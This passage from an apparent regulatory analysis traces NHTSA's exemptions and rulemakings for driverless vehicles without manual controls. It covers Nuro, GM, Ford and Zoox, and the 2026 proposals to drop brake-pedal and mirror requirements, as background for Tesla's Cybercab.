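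With this method, NHTSA did not have to judge how well the R2X drove. The agency warned that it might need to do so for a vehicle that required exemptions from many more standards. A passenger robotaxi could easily raise this issue, because a compliant version would have a brake pedal and a steering wheel that a person might be able to use if the computer failed.

The exemption allowed Nuro to build up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, or 5,000 over two years. It came with conditions that lasted for the life of the vehicles:

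- Nuro had to report crashes within 24 hours and supply recorded data within a further seven days. It also had to provide a detailed account of what the sensors, computer or remote operator did in the 30 seconds before the crash or before a remote operator took over.
- Every 90 days it had to report distance traveled, software changes, traffic violations, hard braking or other sharp accelerations, and encounters with police.
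- It had to stop the whole fleet after a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, and could restart only with NHTSA's approval.
- It had to be able to order every vehicle to stop safely if NHTSA or Nuro found an unreasonable risk.
- It had to keep ownership and control of the vehicles and obey state and local law.

Nuro and a carmakers' trade group had wanted much narrower reporting. Nuro proposed limiting it to a small set of crashes or to the features the exemption covered. NHTSA refused because it wanted the information to oversee the R2X and to help write future rules. The agency can therefore attach conditions about the ADS even when the quality of the ADS played no part in its safety finding. If the company breaks these conditions, NHTSA can end the exemption or take other enforcement action.

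Under the 2026 guidance, NHTSA plans to put some conditions in a separate document called an operational authorization. It would issue the first one together with the exemption, so the manufacturer could start commercial service immediately. The manufacturer could later ask to expand to new areas or add vehicle capabilities without a new exemption.

As the last step, the manufacturer must label the exempted vehicle. The vehicle still carries the manufacturer's certification, but the statement of compliance must end by listing the standards from which the vehicle is exempt and the exemption number, which for Nuro was EX 20-01. A second label with the same information goes on the windshield or a side window.

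In NHTSA's announcement of the decision, Elaine Chao, then Transportation Secretary, said that mirrors and windshields "no longer make sense" on such a vehicle. The case showed that the process could work for a driverless vehicle used commercially. It was also about as easy a case as NHTSA could have received, because the vehicle carried no passengers and travelled at low speeds, and only three substantive requirements were at issue.

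### Three petitions that NHTSA never decided

GM and Ford, which wanted to carry passengers in larger and faster vehicles, filed three exemption petitions between 2018 and 2022 and withdrew all of them before NHTSA decided on any.

| Petition | Filed | Opened for comment | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, car based on the Chevrolet Bolt | January 2018 | 19 March 2019 | Withdrawal in 2020 | 2 to 3 years |
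| Nuro, R2X | 23 October 2018 | 19 March 2019 | Grant on 11 February 2020 | Under 16 months |
| Ford, hybrid with two driving modes | 28 July 2021 | 21 July 2022 | Withdrawal on 13 February 2023 | Over 18 months |
| GM, Cruise Origin | 17 February 2022 | 21 July 2022 | Withdrawal in October 2024 | About 32 months |

GM's first petition covered an electric car without a steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA took more than a year to publish the notice of receipt, which appeared on the same day as Nuro's. The agency had dropped its completeness check less than three months earlier, and that check may well have caused part of the delay. Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, later announced that GM would withdraw the petition and seek permission for the Origin, a vehicle designed from the start for driverless service, according to Just Auto's *Cruise to seek US regulatory approval for hands free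 driving*.

The car in Ford's petition would have had driver controls. Trained staff could use them in a manual mode, and Ford stated that the car would meet every standard in that mode. The controls would not work in driverless mode, and only staff could switch modes, while the car was stationary. Ford believed working controls would be dangerous in driverless mode because passengers might interfere with the computer.

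According to NHTSA's notice of the petition, Ford asked for relief from parts of seven standards, including the rule that requires a foot control for the brakes. It said the car would still meet the braking performance requirements. Ford evidently did not think that complying in one mode was enough. Its caution is relevant to any manufacturer that relies on controls that are present or usable only some of the time, although NHTSA never ruled on whether Ford needed the exemption.

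NHTSA met Ford three times in 2021 but took almost a year to invite public comments. In *Ford Motor Company* (2023), NHTSA announced that Ford had withdrawn its petition and that the agency would take no further action. Reuters' *Ford withdraws petition seeking U.S. approval to deploy self-driving vehicles* (2023) reported that Ford cited its decision to close Argo AI, the company developing its ADS, so the delay does not seem to have been the main reason. According to IET's *Ford scales back driverless ambitions to focus on nearer term technologies*, Ford wrote that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that it would concentrate on less advanced automation that needed no exemption.

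The Origin was the closest of these vehicles to the Cybercab. It had no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and GM wanted to use it for ride-hailing and deliveries. Passengers would sit in two rows facing each other and press a button to start the trip. GM promised that either it or Cruise would control the vehicles for their entire lifetimes.

GM asked for exemptions from nine standards. Six weeks later, NHTSA issued its new crash-protection rule, which made three of the requests unnecessary, according to the agency's July 2022 notice of the petition. The remaining six standards covered gear displays, windshield wipers, lamps, rear visibility, sun visors and seat belt warnings. For each, GM argued either that the requirement was pointless without a human driver or that the Origin achieved the same purpose another way. For instance, the Origin's seat belt warning depended on the start button,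 whereas the standard tied it to an ignition switch.

GM's list did not include the brake standard, No. 135, even though the Origin had no brake pedal. Weight is a likely reason. GM classed the Origin as a multipurpose passenger vehicle with a maximum loaded weight of 3,640 kilograms, and No. 135 covers such vehicles only up to 3,500 kilograms. The standard covers passenger cars of any weight, so the maker of a small two-seat car can't avoid its foot-control rule this way.

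NHTSA asked the public whether it should apply conditions like Nuro's, and whether it could restrict the Origin's speed, roads or weather and then relax the limits as the vehicle proved safe. Because the law requires NHTSA to find that an exemption is in the public interest, it also asked about wheelchair access, service to poorer neighborhoods, energy use and jobs. NHTSA extended the comment period in response to five requests for more time.

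A year later, in August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco argued in its *CCSF to NHTSA Origin Exemption Update* (2023) that no state or federal agency it knew of was collecting data on new hazards from driverless cars. The city wanted NHTSA to make such reporting a condition of any exemption. Cruise was already running other driverless cars in San Francisco, so the city could cite cases of them obstructing its streets.

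That October, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. California revoked the company's driverless permit, and GM took a $583 million charge after pausing Origin production in Detroit, according to Carrier Management (2024). In July 2024 GM put the Origin on hold and turned to a new version of the Bolt (Shepardson, *GM puts self-driving vehicle without steering wheel on hold*, 2024). Quartz reported at the time that NHTSA had still not acted on the petition. GM withdrew the petition in October and announced in December that it would leave the robotaxi business, according to Reuters' *US agency proposes streamline self driving car exemption reviews*.

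The crash and the loss of the permit did great damage to the Origin by themselves, so NHTSA's slowness does not fully explain its end. But GM had already waited about 20 months for an answer before the crash. Neither section 30113 nor Part 555 sets a deadline for a decision. Congress did set one for replica cars, whose makers' registrations take effect automatically if NHTSA does not act within 90 days, or 120 if the registration is incomplete. NHTSA announced faster processing of Part 555 petitions in 2025, and members of Congress have proposed raising the cap.

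GM also took a risk by starting production before it had an exemption. By November 2023 Cruise had told its employees that hundreds of Origins already existed. Under Part 555, an exemption covers vehicles manufactured on or after the date it takes effect, so on that wording a later grant would not have covered those Origins. The same would apply to any Cybercabs Tesla built before it obtained an exemption.

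## Zoox moves from self-certification to an exemption, 2022 to 2026

The case most similar to Tesla's certification of the Cybercab is that of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. While GM and Ford waited for answers to their exemption petitions, Zoox decided that it did not need an exemption. On 30 June 2022 it certified a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals as compliant with every applicable FMVSS. NHTSA challenged the certification for almost three years before Zoox gave in and applied for an exemption.

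Zoox revealed the vehicle in December 2020. It is a small electric carriage with two rows of seats that face each other. It steers with all four wheels and can travel in either direction. Carrier Management gives its top speed as 75 miles per hour. Zoox runs the vehicles itself and does not sell them.

### What NHTSA asked in 2022

Zoox announced its self-certification in July 2022. NHTSA responded on 6 September with its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a list of 20 requests that the company had to answer under oath within two months.

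Several requests concerned the argument that some standards did not apply. NHTSA quoted its definition of a driver and asked who or what, if anyone, Zoox considered the driver. It then asked whether Zoox believed that any standard did not apply because the vehicle lacked a human driver. In a separate request, it asked whether Zoox believed this because the vehicle lacked equipment such as pedals, mirrors and warning lights. In both cases, Zoox had to state whether its certification depended on that belief.

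NHTSA had good reason to treat the missing driver and the missing equipment as separate issues. In its 2016 letter to Google, it had accepted that a computer could be the driver but still refused to excuse the car from having a foot brake.

In other requests, NHTSA asked whether the vehicle had an inside mirror, an outside mirror, a rearview image and a turn signal that canceled itself when a steering wheel turned. It also asked how Zoox had decided which end of the bidirectional vehicle was the front. When it asked about wipers, NHTSA quoted Zoox's statement on Twitter that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue." But Zoox had certified the vehicle as a passenger car, and Standard No. 104 requires a power-driven wiping system.

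NHTSA's most pointed request was about the brake pedal. It asked how the vehicle complied with S5.3.1 of Standard No. 135, the foot-control rule, and what part Zoox's earlier disagreement with the agency had played in its decision to certify the vehicle. In a December 2020 notice on certification, NHTSA had taken the position that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a brake pedal to that rule. Zoox had disagreed in a public comment in January 2021, so it knew the agency's view about 17 months before it certified the vehicle.

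Zoox's knowledge matters because a manufacturer must use reasonable care when it certifies a vehicle. A company that knows how an agency interprets a rule can't claim that the interpretation took it by surprise, even if it honestly believes the agency has misread its own rule.

### How Zoox defended its certification

Zoox (2022) set out a general legal argument in its sworn answer of 7 November. In the public copy, most of the answers about particular standards are redacted; Zoox claimed confidentiality for them in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2022). The public therefore knows how Zoox approached the standards in general, but not exactly how it used that approach to justify certifying a vehicle without a foot brake.

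The Safety Act defines a standard as a minimum standard for performance, and Zoox inferred from this that NHTSA should prescribe results and leave the design to the manufacturer. Where some provisions "could be read to require" particular hardware, Zoox considered their safety purpose, their history and NHTSA's stated reasons. Under this approach, a vehicle would meet the mirror requirement if it could detect traffic behind it, which Zoox's cameras, radar and lidar (laser sensors) can do.

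This is a reasonable account of how NHTSA ought to write standards, but it is less persuasive about what an existing standard requires. NHTSA adopted the foot-control rule in 1995, and a manufacturer that thinks the rule is too specific can ask the agency to change it. If each manufacturer could leave out a required part based on its own view of the part's purpose, the requirement would have little force.

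Zoox also pointed to occasions when NHTSA had read old wording generously to make room for new technology:

- In 1997 NHTSA considered an electronic key card under Standard No. 114. It acknowledged that the wording was not intended for such cards but applied it as best it could.
- In 1999 it considered a hybrid whose engine stopped and restarted automatically, contrary to the literal wording of Standard No. 102. It read the wording in line with its purpose until it could amend the standard.
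- In January 2016 it accepted that a BMW could apply its own brake where Standard No. 114 requires the service brake "to be depressed".

The letters show that NHTSA does not always insist on literal compliance. However, NHTSA wrote them itself, while Zoox acted on its own interpretation. The hybrid and the BMW also had the equipment in question, and the issue was how it worked. The key card supports Zoox's position more, since a new device replaced an old one. But NHTSA refused Google's request on the foot brake a month after the BMW letter, so it evidently did not think the same flexibility applied to a missing pedal.

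Zoox had a stronger case on testing. The December 2020 notice allows a manufacturer that uses reasonable care to certify a vehicle even if NHTSA cannot run its own test on that design. Zoox had assessed compliance with 20 standards using NHTSA's published procedures as written, and with four using minor adjustments. For another three, it had devised its own way of applying the controls but otherwise followed NHTSA's procedure. It had also hired many of the test houses NHTSA uses.

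But NHTSA had rejected certification without a brake pedal in the same notice. A manufacturer can measure stopping distance from a computer's command instead of a foot's pressure and still learn how well the car stops, but no change to the test procedure can meet a requirement for a foot control that the vehicle doesn't have.

(Zoox mentioned that it could have classed the vehicle as a multipurpose passenger vehicle. This would not have avoided the foot-control rule. Zoox later gave the maximum loaded weight as 3,000 kilograms, which is below the 3,500-kilogram limit that probably spared GM's Origin.)

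### The investigation and how it ended

NHTSA was not satisfied with Zoox's certification and opened an Audit Query (AQ23001) into it on 3 March 2023. According to *ODI Resume* (2023), NHTSA's summary of the new case, the agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on "unilaterally developed test procedures" or on its own findings that certain standards did not apply. At the time, the investigation covered a single vehicle.

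NHTSA staff then inspected two vehicles on site. In December 2024, 21 months after opening the case, the agency sent Zoox a report that listed "multiple apparent noncompliances", as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records. An inspection report has less legal force than an initial decision of noncompliance. Zoox sent a written response and kept its vehicles on the road.

In March 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Zoox as arguing that its "AI driver doesn't rely on this equipment to view the world". This is a good reason for NHTSA to drop the mirror rule and could explain why a vehicle without mirrors is safe, but it does not show that the vehicle has the required mirrors. An industry group representing Zoox had asked NHTSA in January to reinterpret its rules to allow vehicles without traditional controls. The dispute threatened to complicate Zoox's dealings with state regulators, because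 officials at the California and Nevada motor vehicle departments had received the inspection report.

After talks with NHTSA, Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption on 5 June 2025. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox still maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It acknowledged NHTSA's position that the standards require certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors even on a vehicle that only a computer can drive. Zoox thought NHTSA could resolve the matter with a new interpretation, but wrote that the agency considered an exemption the only option.

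NHTSA granted the request on 4 August 2025, two months after Zoox made it, and closed the investigation the same day. This was its first demonstration exemption for American-built automated vehicles, though it had exempted 347 imported ones between 2016 and 2024. In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) reasoned that section 30114 does not restrict exemptions by where a vehicle comes from, and that it could grant them without first writing new regulations.

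The exemption came with 28 conditions, including these:

- Zoox could not earn revenue from fares. It had argued that section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, but it had also promised to take no fare revenue during the demonstration.
- It could operate only on approved roads and routes, at no more than 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in the Las Vegas area.
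- It could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of operation, supplied further data and met NHTSA.
- It had to keep the vehicles off the road in heavy rain, snow, heavy fog or smoke, and winds above 25 miles per hour.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over.
- Zoox had to report crashes within one business day. It had five business days to report other incidents, such as a vehicle that sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without help.

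NHTSA also required Zoox to remove or cover every statement on the vehicles that they met all applicable FMVSS. Zoox had to add labels inside and outside each vehicle warning passengers that it was subject to an exemption, and had to tell members of the public the same thing before they boarded.

By then the investigation covered 64 vehicles. The exemption applied to all of them except some from the 2023 model year, which Zoox had taken off public roads. NHTSA's closing summary mentions no fine or recall.

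Each side therefore avoided a ruling that might have gone against it. Zoox gave up its claim of compliance without admitting that the claim had been wrong, and NHTSA brought the fleet under its supervision without defending its reading of the standards in court. The summary calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles when it could have sought an exemption, but it contains no formal decision that the certification was invalid. The case shows what NHTSA believes and how long it may take to act on it, but it does not bind another manufacturer that wants to contest the same point.

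### The commercial exemption of 2026

Zoox could now carry the public but could not charge fares. On 22 August 2025, 18 days after the demonstration exemption, it applied for a Part 555 exemption, which would allow it to do so. NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2025) announced the application in September. The agency then asked the company further questions and invited public comments in March 2026, receiving 120.

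NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption effective 31 July 2026, a little over 11 months after Zoox applied and four days before the first demonstration permission was due to expire. Nuro had waited almost 16 months for its exemption. Zoox's exemption lasts until 31 July 2028.

Zoox relied on the equal-safety ground, although an electric vehicle could also have qualified on the less demanding low-emission ground. The exemption covers parts of eight standards. The table shows what each one regulates and where it most obviously conflicts with a driverless vehicle.

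| Standard | Subject | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | Nobody needs to see the road through the glass |
| No. 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | The same |
| No. 108 | Lamps | Turn-signal and headlamp controls for a person's hand or foot |
| No. 111 | Rear visibility | Mirrors and a rearview image for a driver |
| No. 135 | Brakes | A foot control for the service brakes |
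| No. 201 | Impacts with the interior | Sun visors |
| No. 205 | Window materials | Windows clear enough for a driver to see through |
| No. 208 | Crash protection | Warning labels |

*Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (Federal Register, March 2026), NHTSA's request for comments, cites the missing brake pedal as its example of a design choice that ruled out certification. Zoox left out the pedal because it designed the vehicle never to have a human driver. In 2022, Zoox had certified the same design to every applicable standard, including the one on brakes.

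The eight standards do not include No. 126, on electronic stability control, although its tests rely on a steering wheel. Zoox still has to certify its vehicle to every standard outside the exemption, and for No. 126 it probably relies on a modified test, which the December 2020 notice permits. The exemption is not an endorsement of that certification. But the list of eight fits the distinction in the notice fairly well, since a company can work around a test it can't perform but needs an exemption to leave out a required pedal or mirror.

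### How NHTSA compared safety

NHTSA compared Zoox's vehicle with an equivalent one that fully met the standards, as it had with Nuro's R2X. In the Reuters interview that Carrier Management carried, NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison said that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle".

Braking is an example of such a comparison. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, the relevant question is whether the vehicle stops in no more distance than a car with a brake pedal. Standard No. 135 already sets a limit of 70 meters from 100 km/h. The two vehicles' distances are comparable if the tester measures from the computer's command to brake. Zoox told NHTSA in 2022 that separate brakes at each wheel and active suspension shortened its vehicle's stops.

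A good result would show that the brakes work at least as well without a pedal, but not that the computer brakes when it should. It also would not account for a passenger being able to use a pedal if the computer failed, though Google had seen that ability as a danger in itself.

No single measurement serves the same purpose for mirrors and wipers. They help a person see, while the Zoox vehicle uses cameras, thermal imaging, radar and lidar, with overlapping views in every direction. But in the tweet NHTSA quoted in 2022, Zoox acknowledged that its sensors "must be clear of water and debris to function". A fair comparison with a compliant car therefore has to consider how well the vehicle keeps its sensors clean, even though it doesn't need a clear windshield.

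### The conditions and the limit on numbers

The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, or 5,000 in all. Axios put Zoox's demonstration fleet at 105 vehicles, about 2 percent of that total.

Those 105 vehicles already existed, and until then Part 555 had covered only vehicles built on or after the date of an exemption. NHTSA changed this when it granted the exemption, through an interim final rule announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The rule lets the Administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built earlier, so Tesla could ask NHTSA to cover Cybercabs it had already built, although the agency would not have to agree.

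Zoox cannot sell the vehicles to the public. It must publish maps of where they operate, base all its remote operators in the United States, and report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA will set some operating limits in separate operational authorizations, which it can widen as Zoox's technology matures. It can also withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

The exemption also allows Zoox to certify its vehicles again, with the exempted standards listed on the label. The company needs state and local approval to charge for rides. It said that paid rides in Las Vegas would begin on 10 August 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*.

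### Why NHTSA did not set a bar for the driving

NHTSA's finding of equal safety does not depend on Zoox's software driving as well as a person. In a passage of the decision that Axios quoted, the agency noted that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding whether to grant an exemption.

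The equal-safety ground explains this position. Under it, NHTSA compares the exempted vehicle with one that meets every FMVSS. The compliant vehicle could have mediocre driving software, so if NHTSA demanded better software from Zoox, it would require more of an exempted vehicle than of a compliant one.

This is a narrower view of the agency's role than it took in 2020. In the Nuro decision, it warned that it might need to judge how well a vehicle drove if the vehicle required exemptions from many more standards. Zoox's vehicle looks like such a case, since it carries passengers and needed exemptions from eight standards. A critic could also argue that NHTSA can't find an exemption in the public interest without deciding whether the vehicle drives safely.

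NHTSA still considered how the vehicles drive. It asked Zoox for more information about the ADS before deciding, and it can tighten the conditions if the vehicles drive badly. It also keeps its power over safety defects. In July 2026, after Morrison sent driverless-car developers a letter about vehicles interfering with emergency crews, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke.

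Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft who now co-leads the research firm AUTNMY AI, thinks NHTSA's statement helps Tesla. He told Axios that it "removes any question of Tesla's ADS performance" from self-certification. On Grant's reading, Tesla's reliance on cameras alone, which critics have often attacked, has no bearing on whether the Cybercab meets the standards.

He is right about the standards, but the point helps Tesla less than it seems to. NHTSA's dispute with Zoox was mainly about equipment, including pedals, mirrors and wipers, and good driving software did not resolve it. NHTSA also confirmed its view that the brake and mirror rules apply to a passenger car that no human can drive when it granted Zoox exemptions from them, since Zoox would not have needed the exemptions otherwise.

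Cathy Chase, president of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected that the government was favoring mass deployment when "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". That is too sweeping for driverless cars in general, because a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported by Carrier Management, found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less than human drivers. But the study covered another company's vehicles and software, and NHTSA's comparison of brakes and mirrors doesn't show how safely Zoox's cars drive. Her objection still applies to Zoox until the company's own road record provides that evidence.

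NHTSA plans to write the missing requirements. Morrison expects the first federal safety standards for an ADS by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. To gather data for the standards, the agency is spending $5 million on a partnership with the SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an engineering body, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The project will take three years, so NHTSA may have to start writing the standards before the project ends. Zoox's exemption will expire in July 2028, probably before any of the standards take effect.

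## NHTSA begins rewriting the standards, 2025 to 2026

An exemption helps one manufacturer, for a limited time and usually for a limited number of vehicles. If NHTSA changes a standard, every manufacturer can certify to the new version, with no cap and no expiry date. NHTSA revised the crash-protection standards for cars without driver controls in 2022, but it did not take up most of the others until 2025. By early December 2026 it had proposed changes to six more standards, but none appears to have become final.

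### The AV Framework and faster exemptions

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the Automated Vehicle (AV) Framework on 24 April 2025. It is a program of work and did not itself change any safety standard. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the framework's aims as keeping current driverless operations safe, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers and enabling commercial deployment.

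On the day of the announcement, NHTSA opened the demonstration exemption to American-built vehicles, and Zoox used the exemption that summer. NHTSA also relaxed its crash-reporting order that day. Several companies no longer had to report the same crash, and companies with no crashes to report no longer had to file monthly reports. NHTSA still received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an automated driving system from June to the end of 2025.

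On 13 June 2025 NHTSA announced faster processing of Part 555 exemptions. It attributed the earlier delays mainly to long rounds of follow-up questions about applications and to its attempts to write one fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, even though the software would keep changing. NHTSA responded with guidance on what to submit and with the adjustable operational authorizations that Zoox later received.

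Zoox received its commercial exemption faster under the new approach than Nuro did in 2020, even though Zoox's vehicle was more complicated, but this is only one case.

NHTSA withdrew its proposal for the voluntary AV STEP program in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group quoted by Crowell & Moring, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory.

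### The eight rulemakings

NHTSA announced the first three rulemakings in September 2025, covering gear displays, windshields and lamps. The Department of Transportation's agenda of 7 July 2026 listed eight rulemakings on ten standards, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). NHTSA also counted eight rulemakings when it opened its Cybercab investigation in September 2026.

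| Standard | Change for cars without driver controls | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| No. 102, transmission | No gear-position display | Proposal, 16 March 2026 |
| Nos. 103 and 104, windshield defrosting and wiping | Neither standard would apply | Proposal, 16 March 2026 |
| No. 110, tires | Tire placard goes on the left side of the car | Proposal, 1 April 2026; comments to 1 May |
| No. 135, brakes | No foot or hand control | Proposal, 26 June 2026; comments to 26 August |
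| No. 108, lamps | Fewer manual controls; optional cyan lamps | Proposal announced 23 October 2026; comments to 25 November |
| No. 111, rear visibility | A test of whether the car detects objects | On the agenda, 7 July 2026 |
| No. 126, stability control | Requirements that do not assume a steering wheel | On the agenda, 7 July 2026 |
| Nos. 201 and 208, crash protection | Changes to the sun visor requirement | On the agenda, 7 July 2026 |

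An agenda item is only a plan, which comes before any proposed text or public comment.

The proposals mostly keep the old requirements for ordinary cars and make exceptions for ADS-equipped vehicles without "manually operated driving controls", a term NHTSA defined in its 2022 rule. The exceptions therefore depend on whether a vehicle has such controls, not on whether a computer can be a driver. In 2022 NHTSA left it unclear whether a car with a removable steering wheel counts as having them, so a manufacturer that fitted such a wheel for some trips might not qualify for the exceptions.

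Some of the proposed changes are small. In No. 102, NHTSA would add a few words so that the gear position need not be displayed "in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls". The change to Nos. 103 and 104 goes further and would remove the defrosting and wiping requirements entirely for such vehicles. NHTSA reasons that these systems exist to help a person see the road. The exception would leave manufacturers to keep the vehicle's own sensors clean, subject to NHTSA's power over defects.

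Standard No. 111 tests a reversing camera by checking whether test cylinders appear in its image. NHTSA plans to add requirements to the standard as well as remove one. The agenda describes new "functional requirements pertaining to detection of the test cylinders" for vehicles without human drivers. These could supply the test that NHTSA lacked when it answered Google in 2016.

The lamp proposal would remove manual controls that a driverless vehicle does not need (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). It would also let manufacturers fit cyan lamps that light up only when nobody is expected to watch the road. The lamps would be optional (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*).

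Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggests the changes suit Tesla in particular. They would certainly help Tesla, but Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel either, and NHTSA announced the lamp rulemaking a year before the Cybercab entered service.

The eight rulemakings may not remove every obstacle, because the ten standards do not include No. 205, on window materials, or No. 101, on controls and displays. Zoox's exemption includes part of No. 205, and Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes No. 101 as a candidate for later revision. A manufacturer might still need an exemption or a favorable interpretation for those two standards, depending on its design.

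### The proposal on brake pedals

The brake proposal matters most to the Cybercab because it would change the foot-control rule in S5.3.1 of No. 135. That rule and the requirement for a hand or foot control for the parking brake would apply only to vehicles with manually operated driving controls. An automated car that kept its manual controls would still have to meet all the existing requirements.

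In a car without such controls, on-board systems would have to be able to apply both brakes without a command from outside the vehicle. This does not appear to prevent a remote operator from also asking the car to stop.

The stopping distances would not change, including the 70-meter limit in the main test and a separate limit of 89 meters for a stop with hot brakes. NHTSA would change how a tester starts the stop and measures it:

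1. The "service brake control" would no longer have to be a pedal. It could be a component such as a linear actuator, which turns an electronic command into a mechanical push on the brakes.
2. The tester would apply an input specified by the manufacturer, in place of a set force on the pedal.
3. The measurement would begin when the electronic braking command is transmitted. In a car with a pedal, it would still begin when force reaches the pedal.

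NHTSA considers the two starting points equivalent, according to Crowell & Moring. But if a manufacturer could start measuring from a signal late in the chain of braking commands, the measured stopping distance would be shorter even though the car stopped no sooner. At 100 km/h, starting a tenth of a second later would shorten the measurement by about 2.8 meters, or 4 percent of the permitted distance.

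Ganesh M Shete, a vehicle safety and compliance specialist, writes in Automotive Testing Technology International that the industry has not agreed on which digital signal corresponds to a person's emergency stop. Outside test laboratories, including those working for NHTSA, would also need the manufacturer's confidential signal data to send the right command.

Shete raises another difficulty with hot brakes, which grip less well. A driverless car's controller may automatically increase the pressure when it detects that the car is slowing too little. NHTSA has not settled whether this correction should stay on during the test. Leaving it on would test the system that passengers would depend on, while turning it off would reveal more about the brakes themselves.

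The warning light for brake faults would have to be visible from every seat, since there would be no driver to see it. NHTSA reasoned that passengers need the information to decide whether to use the vehicle, and asked whether an app notification might work better. The parking brake would still have to hold the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes and stay engaged by mechanical means alone, but it would no longer have to be a friction brake.

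The proposal does not cover how a passenger could make the car stop. Sidley quotes a footnote in which NHTSA says it "is taking no position at this time." The agency intends to use its power over defects for now and address the issue later in standards for automated driving systems. Those standards would also cover whether the computer brakes when it should.

NHTSA first asked for comments by 27 July 2026, then extended the deadline to 26 August after a request from the law firm Varnum. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) cautioned against removing manual brake controls. It argued that emergency crews have relied on them to handle vehicles safely, and that losing them would be a particular concern when a vehicle stops working.

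AAMVA's objection is stronger than the general worry that passengers might want a pedal, because it covers cases where the computer can no longer control the car. A mechanically held parking brake should keep a disabled car from rolling away, but emergency crews may need to release it to move the car. NHTSA could meet the objection without restoring the pedal, for instance by requiring an external release, though that would be a new requirement.

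### Whether any of the changes is in force

On 25 June 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to drop the manual brake pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles, but the requirement remained in force. Some reports made the change sound finished, including Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), published the same day. On 3 September, NHTSA still hoped to finish the updates "in the coming months". The comment period for the lamp proposal ran until 25 November.

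NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026, but according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), they were part of an effort to remove obsolete text from the regulations. They were separate from the eight rulemakings on driverless vehicles. The department's Automated Vehicles National Strategy, released on the day the Cybercab service began, did not change any regulations, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

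NHTSA proposed that the changes to Nos. 103 and 104 apply only to vehicles built 180 days or more after the final rule. If it published that rule on 1 January 2027, the changes would first apply to vehicles built at the end of June. The tire-placard change would take effect as soon as it became final, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026).

A car's certificate refers to the standards in effect on the date the car was made, so a new brake rule would let Tesla certify later Cybercabs without a pedal but would not make earlier certificates valid. For cars already built, Tesla would have to show that they met the old rule or obtain some other relief.

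### The cap and the bills in Congress

Until the new rules take effect, Part 555 exemptions are capped at 2,500 vehicles a year, which limits how many driverless cars a large manufacturer can build without the required equipment. The cap is set by statute, so NHTSA cannot raise it. Members of Congress have tried to raise it for years. The 2017 version of the SELF DRIVE Act, which passed the House but not the Senate, would have raised it in stages to 100,000, still far below the millions of Cybercabs Tesla wants to build.

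A House panel advanced the current version in February 2026, but it had not become law by the end of June, when Sidley wrote that Congress was continuing to consider legislation. The cap was still 2,500 when NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption on 31 July.

New standards would make the cap less important, because a manufacturer that can certify its car does not need an exemption. A higher cap would mainly help manufacturers if the rulemakings were slow or their designs conflicted with standards NHTSA had not yet changed.

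### Standards for the driving itself

The eight rulemakings adapt rules about equipment but do not set minimum requirements for how well an ADS drives. On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it had begun work on such requirements, which it expects to become one or more new FMVSS.

According to the agenda, NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for an ADS and devise objective, repeatable tests for them. One competency might be giving way to an ambulance. NHTSA would also look for measures that predict and track safety results for each competency. Its three-year partnership with the SAE Industry Technologies Consortia is meant to gather data for this work.

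The United States, along with China, Japan and Europe, also voted for a global regulation on automated driving, which a United Nations body adopted on 24 June 2026. The draft that NHTSA put out for comment in January required a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and an assessment of how the manufacturer manages safety. Such requirements suit the European system of prior approval better than an FMVSS, which must use objective terms.

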